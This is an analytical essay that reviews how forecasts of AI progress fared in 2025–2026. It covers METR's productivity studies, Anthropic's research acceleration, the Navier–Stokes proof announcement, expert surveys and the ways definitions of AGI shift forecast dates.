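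AI 2027 got some details wrong. It put the other companies three to nine months behind the leader, whereas the group thinks the gap among American companies was no more than two months. It also described a model that was "great at helping with AI research", but in 2025 AI helped a lot with coding and much less with the rest of AI research. The scenario also said that chatbots would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless a user provoked them. The group lists xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" as a possible counterexample, though users had partly prompted it.

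The group deserves credit for publishing its numerical predictions in advance and its grades in a spreadsheet, so that anyone can redo the arithmetic. The qualitative grades deserve less trust. The group itself decided what counted as "fairly accurate", and it admits that one passage, on how companies train models to follow written rules, was already true when it published the scenario. A reader who commented on the grading also asked how the group could measure a lead of zero to two months without naming the leader. Grading by independent people who hadn't seen the group's verdicts would be a better test.

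Revenue has grown faster than the scenario forecast for the end of 2026, while time horizons have lagged behind. The scenario put the leading company's annualised revenue at $55 billion, which Anthropic had passed by September. A typical run of the group's 2025 model gave an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, but the longest that METR had published before November was only a few hours. A third forecast, an uplift of 1.9 on AI software research, is much harder to check.

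### Developers who thought they were faster

METR found in a randomised trial in early 2025 that people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. It recruited 16 experienced developers, who chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools, and the developers recorded how long the work took.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it than when they couldn't. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%. After finishing the work, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

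The slowdown is weak evidence about AI in late 2026, because it was measured in only 16 developers who knew their projects unusually well, using tools that are now out of date. The developers' mistaken belief about their own speed is more worrying for forecasters, because most later figures for uplift come from asking people how much faster AI makes them.

METR repeated the experiment with newer tools. Developers from the first trial now needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. FeedBagel's *METR Adjusts Developer Productivity Experiment Design Due to Unreliable AI Impact Data* reports that METR called the data "an unreliable signal" of AI's current effect on productivity. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they avoided the trial or kept some of their tasks out of it.

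This probably made AI look less useful than it was. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them but doesn't help with the other six. AI would save her two hours out of ten. If she withholds those four tasks from the trial because she doesn't want to do them without AI, the trial will show no time saved.

In May, METR (2026) described a survey in which technical workers estimated in three ways how much AI had increased the value of their work. For one of the three, they also gave estimates for March 2025 and March 2027. METR's *Featured Research* reports median answers of 1.4 to 2 times from 349 respondents, who expected the effect to grow. METR doubts that the effect is that large. Given how wrong the developers in the trial were, medians this far apart don't establish whether AI has made most such workers 1.2 or 2 times as productive.

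### What eight times as much code implies

Counting code avoids the problem of people misjudging their own speed. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic found that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the measure is based on lines of code, regardless of quality.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how much faster research must have become for engineers to merge that much code. He assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before 2025. In every standard economic model he tried, coding agents alone sped up research by a factor of more than 2. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

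A simple model shows how much depends on the first assumption. Suppose research output is the amount of code raised to the power *c*, multiplied by other work raised to the power 1−*c*, and only the amount of code changes. If *c* is one half, eight times as much code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. If *c* is one third, the factor is 2. But if AI-written code needs twice as many lines to do the same job, the amount of useful code has quadrupled, and the factors fall to 2 and about 1.6. Anthropic could settle much of this disagreement by measuring how many lines its engineers now use for comparable jobs.

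Two 2026 studies, one by Demirer, Musolff and Yang and the other by He and colleagues, found that code output rose far more than software releases did. Before each release, somebody still has to decide what belongs in it, test it and fix what fails. If those steps take as long as before, faster coding mostly means that more code waits for them. Anthropic's eightfold increase in code could therefore have come with a much smaller increase in the number of better models.

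Anthropic's staff have reported even larger productivity gains than the code count suggests. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets the fourfold claim in its plainest sense: Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all AI help if its technical staff instead worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The author considers a gain of that size very unlikely, and writes that he would expect major AI advances far sooner if he believed it.

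By October the staff's estimates had tripled. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research as a whole had become 12 times as fast and accounted for half of progress, Anthropic's models would be improving 6.5 times as fast as before. METR found nothing close to that when it looked at the company's data. The answers came from informal polls on the company's chat system, and METR treated them as very weak evidence.

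### Milestones that laboratories grade themselves

OpenAI set a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and announced that month that it had done so, by its own measurements. It defines the intern as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI chose the goal, the definition and the measurements, so the announcement is mainly evidence that it could keep to its own schedule.

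OpenAI's later data suggests that the intern needs a lot of help. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. If their success rate keeps falling with task length as it does between OpenAI's two published ranges, they would complete only about 21% of tasks that take two eight-hour days. OpenAI may still have met the milestone, because the definition allows for human direction and doesn't set a minimum success rate. But a manager who read "does tasks of a few days" and expected finished work would usually not get it.

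OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A useful forecast about that goal would have to include how often the system must succeed and who checks whether it has.

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, though humans supervised the work and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Todd extended this data and expects Claude to be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year.

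The date depends heavily on which curve is fitted. Starting from 1% in February, a straight line gives 51% in February 2027 and 100% a year later. A line through the log-odds gives 92% in February 2027. They differ this much because there are only two data points and the first is close to zero.

Neither curve measures how important the work is. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's understanding that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. So Claude could lead half of the company's projects while people still did the most important ones.

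### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best evidence on the pace of progress inside a company comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staff numbers, and internal surveys, and METR held about 15 interviews with key employees. METR takes no payment for such work, although the companies it evaluates give it free access to their models.

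METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Taking other evidence into account as well, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice the old rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

Much of the evidence for an acceleration comes from models that outsiders cannot test. Zvi thinks someone looking only at public models could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and that the rate was otherwise unchanged. The investigation also covered three unreleased models, whose training ended between July and October. Anthropic had published an estimate of about 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9.

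The acceleration may look larger than it is because the index consists of easily checked tasks. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like an acceleration. Naam suspects that much of the publicly visible speed-up was Anthropic catching up with its competitors. Anthropic could have learned from their models which approaches work, in which case a doubling of Anthropic's pace wouldn't mean that the best AI in the world was improving twice as fast.

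The redactions are a bigger problem. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, but accepted that removing them makes METR's work harder to check.

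METR's reviews suggest that Anthropic has understated its progress, even though a company preparing to sell shares has a reason to exaggerate. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support the company's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk through automated research. In November, METR said that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. According to Zvi, METR's own team hadn't expected much acceleration, so its conclusion probably didn't just reflect its expectations.

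### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though it considers that number very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also thinks that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since.

By METR's central estimates, the pace rose to 1.9 times its old level, and AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Naam describes as the point at which AI doubles the company's pace of progress. Cotra reads METR's report and the policy as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. But if AI itself must cause the whole doubling, 1.7 falls short. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8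 for the total becomes 1.4 to 2.4 for AI's part, which includes 2, so the evidence doesn't settle the question on that reading. It is still close enough that Anthropic should prepare as if it had crossed the threshold.

Naam reports that two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis doesn't establish how much of the gain came from AI. Imas has a conflict of interest as Director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind (interview, *What remains scarce after AGI*, 2026), which competes with Anthropic. But the objection is still reasonable, because a company that hires more researchers and runs more experiments should make faster progress even if AI doesn't help anyone.

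METR's confident finding doesn't answer this, because training compute is only one input. Anthropic could have spent more on staff, data or small experiments without growing its training runs any faster. METR did see figures on staff and several kinds of computing, so its judgement is more credible than an outsider's guess, but readers can't check how it used those figures.

The two sides may also be classifying some of the same spending differently. If Anthropic spends an extra $100 million on running Claude as a research assistant, an economist can call this more spending on inputs and METR can call it progress due to AI, and both would be right. The difference matters to forecasters because, if money runs short, an acceleration that depends on ever larger spending would fade, while one that comes from better models at the same cost would not.

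### Was the forecast of 1.9 right?

AI 2027 predicted an uplift of 1.9 in the speed of software research by the end of 2026. METR's estimate is the same number, but it measures how much faster models improved, which also depends on computing power.

If research and computing power each supply half of progress, AI's part of the acceleration, 0.72, must come entirely from the research half. Research would then be going about 2.4 times as fast as before, well above AI 2027's figure of 1.9. This fits Zvi's view that events are several months ahead of the scenario. However, the result depends heavily on the estimate of overall acceleration. If the true acceleration is only 1.3, research is going about 1.5 times as fast and AI 2027's forecast was too high, whereas an acceleration of 3 would put research at 4.2 times its earlier speed.

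More cautious forecasters did worse when judged against METR's central estimate. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and the upper end of that range only reaches the lowest figure that METR considers unsurprising. His forecast would look better if Imas and Garicano are right that inputs explain much of the change and if Greenblatt meant only the part due to AI. If progress sped up by a factor of 1.9 in total, he would be right only if AI accounted for no more than a third of the acceleration.

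METR saw no sign that limits on methods, computing power or data would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, because its understanding of those limits changed several times during the investigation. Other organisations can check part of the estimate sooner, once Anthropic releases the models it trained between July and October, by testing whether the scores rise as steeply as METR reported. McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands against its threshold.

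## Can a forecast that general AI is a few years away be tested?

If someone says in 2026 that general AI is three years away, nobody can score the forecast until 2029, when the score may come too late to be useful. But people can test parts of it sooner by checking how earlier forecasts of the same kind turned out, whether the forecaster's date moves as it should over time, and whether AI is gaining the abilities that ought to come first.

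### Forecasts that are already due

*2025 in AI predictions*, one of a yearly series of reviews, grades several forecasts of general AI, or something close to it, that fell due in 2025:

| Forecaster | Forecast | What would count | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI will "probably" be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Not defined | Mostly false |
| Victor Taelin, 2024 | His company, HOC, will have AGI by the end of 2025 | An algorithm that proves theorems in a proof assistant as well as he does | False |
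| Aidan McLau, 2024 | 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models solves a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025 | A solution to one of the problems | False |
| @kimmonismus, 2025 | With six more months of improvement, the agent Manus will replace half of all white-collar jobs | Share of jobs | False |

Taelin, a programmer, said he was willing to bet up to 100k on his forecast. It is the easiest of the four to judge because he could run the algorithm's work and his own through a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, and compare the results. But the definition is narrow, and a system could meet it and still be unable to book a flight. Musk's forecast is too broad. In 2025, AI could already recall more facts than any person but still failed at things most people find easy, so the reviewer could only call the forecast "mostly" false.

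Most of the forecasts for 2025 in the review overestimated AI. The reviewer warns that this is partly a selection effect, since people who make striking predictions about AI in the next year tend to expect a lot from it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who expected little, correctly predicted that no system would solve more than four tasks on an agreed list by the end of 2025.

One miss is weak evidence against a forecaster, but a run of misses is much stronger. In 2025 Musk said that AI smarter than any human at anything might arrive that year and, if not, would arrive in 2026 "for sure". Suppose he meant a 60% chance for the first forecast and 95% for the second. If 2026 also ends without such a system, he will have missed twice, which a well-calibrated forecaster would do only 0.4 × 0.05 = 2% of the time. The two chances can be multiplied because the second forecast already assumes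 that the first one failed.

David Patterson went further and said there was "zero chance" of not reaching AGI, which he defined as AI capable of doing all jobs, by the end of 2026. Taken literally, that forecast has an infinite log loss if he is wrong. In October, OpenAI's agents were still failing at most of the company's own four-to-eight-hour research tasks.

These misses count against people who said "next year", but only slightly against someone who gives general AI a 20% chance of arriving each year, since she would have expected 2025 to pass without it.

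### How a date should move

A forecaster who expects to change her mind in a particular direction should change it now. Suppose she gives general AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030, and a company is about to release a new model. She thinks there is a 25% chance that it will be impressive, in which case she'll raise her figure to 60%. Otherwise she'll lower it to 20%. Weighted by their chances, these two figures average 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%, which is where she started. In general,

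$$P_{\text{now}}=\mathbb{E}\left[P_{\text{later}}\right]$$

so a coherent forecaster's expected revision is zero. If her probability rises year after year, she has probably been ignoring what her earlier revisions should have taught her.

The size of the revisions is informative too. If a forecaster starts at probability *p*, the squares of all her revisions until the answer is known should add up to *p*(1−*p*) on average. That is 0.25 for a starting probability of 50%. The squares of just three swings of 30 percentage points add up to 0.27, so someone who swings like that on many questions is overreacting to news. This test is hard to apply to most forecasters of general AI, because they publish a median date instead of a probability for a fixed date. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project is an exception. The group's summer 2026 update lists his chances of an Automated Coder as 60%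 by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, so anyone can track how those two numbers change.

A consistent forecaster's mean date should not change on average, but her median date can. The forecaster who gives general AI a 20% chance each year has a mean wait of five years. If general AI comes in the first year, that is four years earlier than her mean, and if it doesn't, her mean moves one year later. These changes balance, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. But her median is always about three years away, so it moves a year later with every year that passes without general AI. She could say "about three years" ten years running without contradicting herself, although her own figures imply only an 11% chance that general AI would take more than ten years.

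The median can also move later by more than the time that has passed. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. If 2027 ends without AGI, he has to remove the first 25% and rescale the rest to total 100%. His new median is the year by which he originally gave AGI a 62.5% chance, which is about 2039 or 2040 on a straight line between his figures. The median would move more than five years later only because AGI hadn't arrived by the end of 2027.

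### The Metaculus date moved later

Metaculus has a long-running question about when someone will publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI. In August 2025 the crowd's median forecast was April 2027, 20 months away. In July 2026 it was August 2028, 25 months away. The forecast date moved 16 months later in 11 months.

How much of that comes from waiting alone depends on the shape of the forecast. The table starts from a median of 20 months and lets 11 months pass without any news:

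| Initial forecast | Shift in the median |
|---|---|
| Every month in the next 40 equally likely | 5.5 months later |
| Same chance every month for as long as it hasn't happened | 11 months later |
| Long tail: the chance of still waiting after *t* months is 20/(20+*t*) | 22 months later |

The actual shift of 16 months falls between the second and third rows. It could mean that forecasters thought AI was progressing more slowly than they had expected, or that they had always allowed for a very long wait. The published medians aren't enough to tell which.

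The question's rules may also explain some of it. A single system has to pass a Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT and learn to explore the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within the equivalent of 100 hours of play. AI has long been good at some of these, but someone has to test one system on all four and report the result. A company gains little by doing that in 2026, so a forecaster who noticed this would choose a later date, however capable she thought AI was.

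### The AI 2027 forecasters moved later and then earlier

Kokotajlo and Lifland, two of the people behind AI 2027, moved their forecasts later in 2025 and then earlier in 2026. Their dates are for an Automated Coder, which is well short of general AI but which they think will speed up the remaining progress. The scenario's original forecast, from April 2025, had a median of roughly 2028. Lifland's own was 2030, for a slightly more demanding milestone. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved these medians to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

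Each man therefore ended up close to his original date, although a year had passed. Since waiting pushes a median forecast later, the return to the old dates means both had seen more encouraging evidence than they expected. Coherent revisions should also move back and forth like this.

Not all of the 2026 shift came from new measurements. Kokotajlo lowered the 80% time horizon that he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his doubling time of four months. The shift was about a year and a half, so up to a third of it came from lowering the requirement. He may well have been right to lower it, but that part of the shift reflects a change of opinion about what coding requires, not faster AI progress.

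The group's next update moved its dates slightly earlier again. Kokotajlo's inputs for the uplift method put the milestone 21 months away, in roughly spring 2028. Some of the forecasters had already assumed that nobody would slow AI down, so it's hard to tell how much making this assumption explicit changed their dates. The group shortened its timelines once more after METR's November report on Anthropic.

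In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project explains that uncertainty about when an automated coder will arrive should shrink on average as data comes in. It adds that uncertainty may grow if the milestone starts to seem further off, because the remaining probability then spreads over more years.

### AI researchers keep moving their date earlier

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times about "high-level machine intelligence". AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines this as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are supposed to consider whether it is feasible, not whether anyone has adopted it. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the number of respondents in each round, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026),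 a Hungarian news report, gives the dates:

| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

For the latest round of its survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. The answers date from December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish them until September 2026.

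The forecast date moved earlier all three times, by 19 years in total, although the passage of time should have moved it slightly later. The wait shrank from 45 years to 18 over eight years. Three revisions are few, and different people answered each time, so this doesn't prove the forecasts incoherent. But anyone using the 2042 date should expect the next survey to give an earlier one, and should already adjust their own estimate in that direction.

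A worse problem is that the survey's answers are inconsistent. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation would be automatable, the date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. The two should be close, because occupations consist of tasks. Sarma and colleagues attribute an earlier gap of this kind to the fact that automating all labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the question was when firms could automate every job, not when they would, so this isn't a good explanation. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, and until someone does, neither date deserves much trust on its own.

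### Did the hard mathematics come first?

A precursor is an ability that should appear before general AI. One demanding precursor in the 2024 survey was solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. According to Todd, the median forecast for when AI would do this was about 2054.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem is whether, under the equations that describe how fluids flow, a fluid that starts in smooth motion can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 agents found the proof using an unreleased model, and that another model then took 17 hours to formalise it in Lean,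 a proof assistant.

If a researcher in December 2024 had a median date of 2054 and thought the chance was the same every year, she would have put about 4% on a solution by September 2026. Forecasters with much more recent information did badly too. Todd had put 7% on a solution by December 2027, which he now calls "woefully off". Two weeks before the announcement, The Decoder wrote that the six remaining problems were as far beyond AI as they were beyond people. AI hadn't solved anything in the two hardest categories of Epoch AI's list of open problems, and GPT-6 Astra had tried the Millennium problems without success. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought more computing power might change that.

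#### How far the proof has been checked

The Lean check confirms that each step of the argument follows from the one before, which makes an elementary mistake very unlikely. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the Clay Institute's problem, with the right definitions. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that OpenAI claims to have proved statements C and D in the institute's formulation, which concern the breakdown of smooth flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the check gives mathematicians confidence in the result, but adds "if the result holds up to further scrutiny".

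In *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, Stan (2026) objected that OpenAI had announced the result on a call with reporters. That objection was soon outdated, because OpenAI's post from the same day links to both a paper and the Lean code. In late October Todd wrote that formal validation could still take several years. The Clay Institute can't accept the proof before late 2028 under its two-year publication rule.

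There is also a dispute over how much of the work was AI's own. OpenAI says it began work on 1 September after hearing rumours that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had settled a related problem. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that rumours of their method had reached OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledges that the pair were first to solve their own problem, but maintains that it was a different problem. If a human idea guided the agents, the result is weaker evidence of what AI can do alone.

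The same details determine which forecasts count as correct. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance of a date before 2030. On the same site, isinlor (2020) asked only whether AI would solve the next Millennium problem, and forecasters put the chance at 38% in November 2025. OpenAI's proof could resolve the second question as "yes" without meeting the first question's requirements. Todd's 7% may even score well if he was answering the expert panel's question, which depends on the Clay Institute's two-year rule.

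Even if the Navier–Stokes proof fails, the forecast of 2054 was probably far too late. In July 2026 Alpöge announced that AI had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous old problem about polynomials. Fortune (2026) reports that mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning. In May, an OpenAI model had also disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős.

#### What the mathematics implies for general AI

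The researchers surveyed in 2024 expected machines to do every human task by 2042 and to solve a major open problem 12 years later. AI apparently solved the problem first, while it was still worse than people at much ordinary work. The order the researchers expected wasn't absurd, since human mathematicians have solved only one Millennium problem themselves.

This result could mean that the researchers' dates are too late across the board, and general AI is much closer than 2042. Or it could mean that mathematics was never a good precursor, because computers can check proofs and AI can therefore practise on them endlessly. Suppose someone gave general AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030. If she thinks a result like this one was three times as likely if general AI arrives by 2030 than if it doesn't, her estimate should rise to 43%. If she thinks it was only 1.2 times as likely, her estimate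 should rise to 23%.

The lower figure looks too cautious, because AI has also beaten forecasts on research-level problems, software tasks and revenue. But Todd notes that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now. If AI could already do most jobs, such effects should be appearing somewhere, even with slow adoption. The evidence from precursors therefore supports earlier dates for abilities that computers can check, but gives much weaker support for earlier dates if general AI is defined by whole occupations.

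### How the definition sets the date

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel uses a definition of that kind. In April and May 2026, the institute asked about a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The milestone counts as reached when more than half the panel agrees that such a system exists.

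The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median year of 2050. The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree this century, so it is easy to misquote. The overall chance by 2050 is half of 80%, or about 40%. The conditional forecast reaches 75% in 2065, so the overall chance passes 50% around 2057 or 2058. These overall figures are approximate, because the two medians may come from different experts. Superforecasters had a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047.

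A footnote to the institute's post describes AGI differently, as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. This is a much higher standard than the 90th percentile, so panellists who agreed about AI could give different dates depending on which version they remembered.

Looser definitions give much earlier dates. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on the website Cybernews's October 2026 survey of 103 researchers. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. About 22% said that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. The median answer was within about five years, against more than thirty for the institute's experts. The survey was small and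 covered different people, but the definitions probably explain much of the gap. A system can meet Cybernews's definition and still be bad at many tasks, while a single occupation that is hard to automate is enough to delay the panel's date.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, and experts gave 9%. If he does, the log loss will be 6.6 bits for the superforecasters and 3.5 bits for the experts. The superforecasters' heavy penalty could depend on which definition of AGI he prefers.

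### Was GPT-6 Astra general AI?

The argument over definitions became public in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the model might mark the start of the AGI era. OpenAI also said that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve.

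The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The foundation treats 62.7% as the score for comparing models from different companies.

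Both scores are valid, but they answer different questions. The first is better for comparing companies' models, because a special harness could raise any model's score. The second is better for finding out whether AI can solve these puzzles at all, since customers can use OpenAI's features too. The forecast "AI will solve ARC-AGI-3 in 2026", with no harness specified, would be true with one harness and false with the other.

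Neither score makes Astra general AI under the stricter definitions. The foundation said it wasn't claiming that Astra is general AI, and Marcus disputed that it is. Solving new puzzles is a sign of flexible learning, but the expert panel's definition also requires Astra to beat most accountants at accounting and most lawyers at law. There is a reasonable case that Astra meets the Cybernews definition. People who agree on everything Astra did can therefore still disagree about whether general AI arrived in September, because they define it differently.

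### Forecasts for 2027 that are still open

Several well-known forecasts fall due in 2027. All but the AI Futures and Alexander entries come from the collection in *2025 in AI predictions*:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work through complex tasks for days or weeks | Early 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | An Automated Coder, if progress continues at 75% of AI 2027's pace | Mid-2027 |
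| Taylor G. Lunt | Nobody will be making games of 2025 quality in a single month | July 2027 |
| Kevin Roose, journalist | One or more companies will claim to have created AGI | End of 2027 |
| Miles Brundage, policy researcher | "Something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" | End of 2027 |
| Scott Alexander | 25% chance of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2027 |

Roose's forecast will be the easiest to score because it is about what companies claim, and Brockman's hint came close to making it true in 2026. But it is also the least informative about AI, since a company can make the claim whenever it likes. Lunt's forecast is more useful because he was answering a specific prediction in AI 2027, so the same games will be evidence for one forecast and against the other. An Automated Coder will be harder to recognise from outside a company, because the test is whether the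 company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI, and no company has to make that choice.

If none of these systems appears by the end of 2027, some forecasters will lose much more credibility than others. Suppose Anthropic's "we expect" meant a 70% chance of such a system by then. Anthropic would have given a 30% chance that none would appear, while Alexander gave 75%, so that outcome would favour Alexander's forecast over Anthropic's by a factor of 2.5. It would also favour a forecast that gave such a system a 2% chance over Alexander's, but only by a factor of 1.3, which is too little to show that general AI is decades away.

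## Why do the forecasts miss, and who misses least?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated what AI can do and overestimated its effect on jobs. Neither hype nor caution can explain both errors, so forecasters must be making several different mistakes.

### How the errors arise

When growth speeds up, a forecaster has to guess whether the new rate will last. Todd writes that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, and his forecasts were too low. This kind of error grows with time. Suppose a quantity used to triple every year and now grows tenfold every year. A forecast at the midpoint on a logarithmic scale would have it growing about 5.5-fold a year. If the fast trend holds, that forecast will be too low by a factor of 1.8 after one year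 and 3.3 after two.

Todd also misread low benchmark scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. This mistake makes forecasts too low while a benchmark is far from saturated. He says he corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterwards.

Starting from an outdated value also makes a forecast too low if the quantity is growing. If the quantity doubles every four months, starting from a four-month-old figure halves the forecast. This contributed to the 20-point miss on Cybench that Epoch AI examined, because the survey gave people an old score.

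Over-reacting to one release can make a forecast too optimistic or too pessimistic. Twyman writes in *Daily AI Report from D.C* that the podcaster Rob Wiblin concluded in early 2026 that AI was in a slump, then reversed his view within about two months, mainly because of what programmers were doing with Claude Opus 4.5. Wiblin also showed that extrapolating from a few months of data can mislead, since Anthropic's revenue would equal the world's economic output in early 2028 if it kept growing at its recent rate.

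METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 caused a similar reaction. Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the 16-hour time horizon covered only software tasks, required only 50% success, and came from a model that was close to trend on Epoch AI's broader index. These were good reasons not to fit a new trend to one data point. But the fast trend in time horizons continued, so people who raised their forecasts that week were probably more accurate than those who didn't.

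Forecasts of AI's usefulness tend to be too high when they rely on test scores. Todd used Anthropic's version of the capabilities index to estimate that the best models could complete tasks that take 30 to 40 hours. Naam cites this estimate as an example of the mistake, and calculates that AI 2027's estimate of the length of real research tasks AI could handle was more than 100 times too high. As with his other ratios, part of that gap depends on whose hours are used to measure a task's length.

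The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton made a related mistake in 2016, when he said people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at reading scans within five years. According to AI Forecast Ledger, the number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 to 36,024 between 2014 and 2023. In an interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), Hinton said he had based his idea of the job on a former student who only read scans and never talked to patients. He had also overlooked that hospitals would order more scans once reading them became cheaper. If AI halves the time needed for each scan and the number of scans doubles, hospitals need as many radiologists as before. A forecast of job losses can therefore be too high even if the forecaster is right about the technology.

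Readers sometimes mistake which question the forecasters answered. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had most closely followed a slow, moderate or rapid scenario. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, then changed the wording after readers objected. A panellist could be 95% sure that progress will be slow and still answer 75% for the slow scenario, because she expects a quarter of her colleagues to disagree about what happened. The misreading can make a forecast look too high or too low, and it is especially hard to notice because both numbers are percentages.

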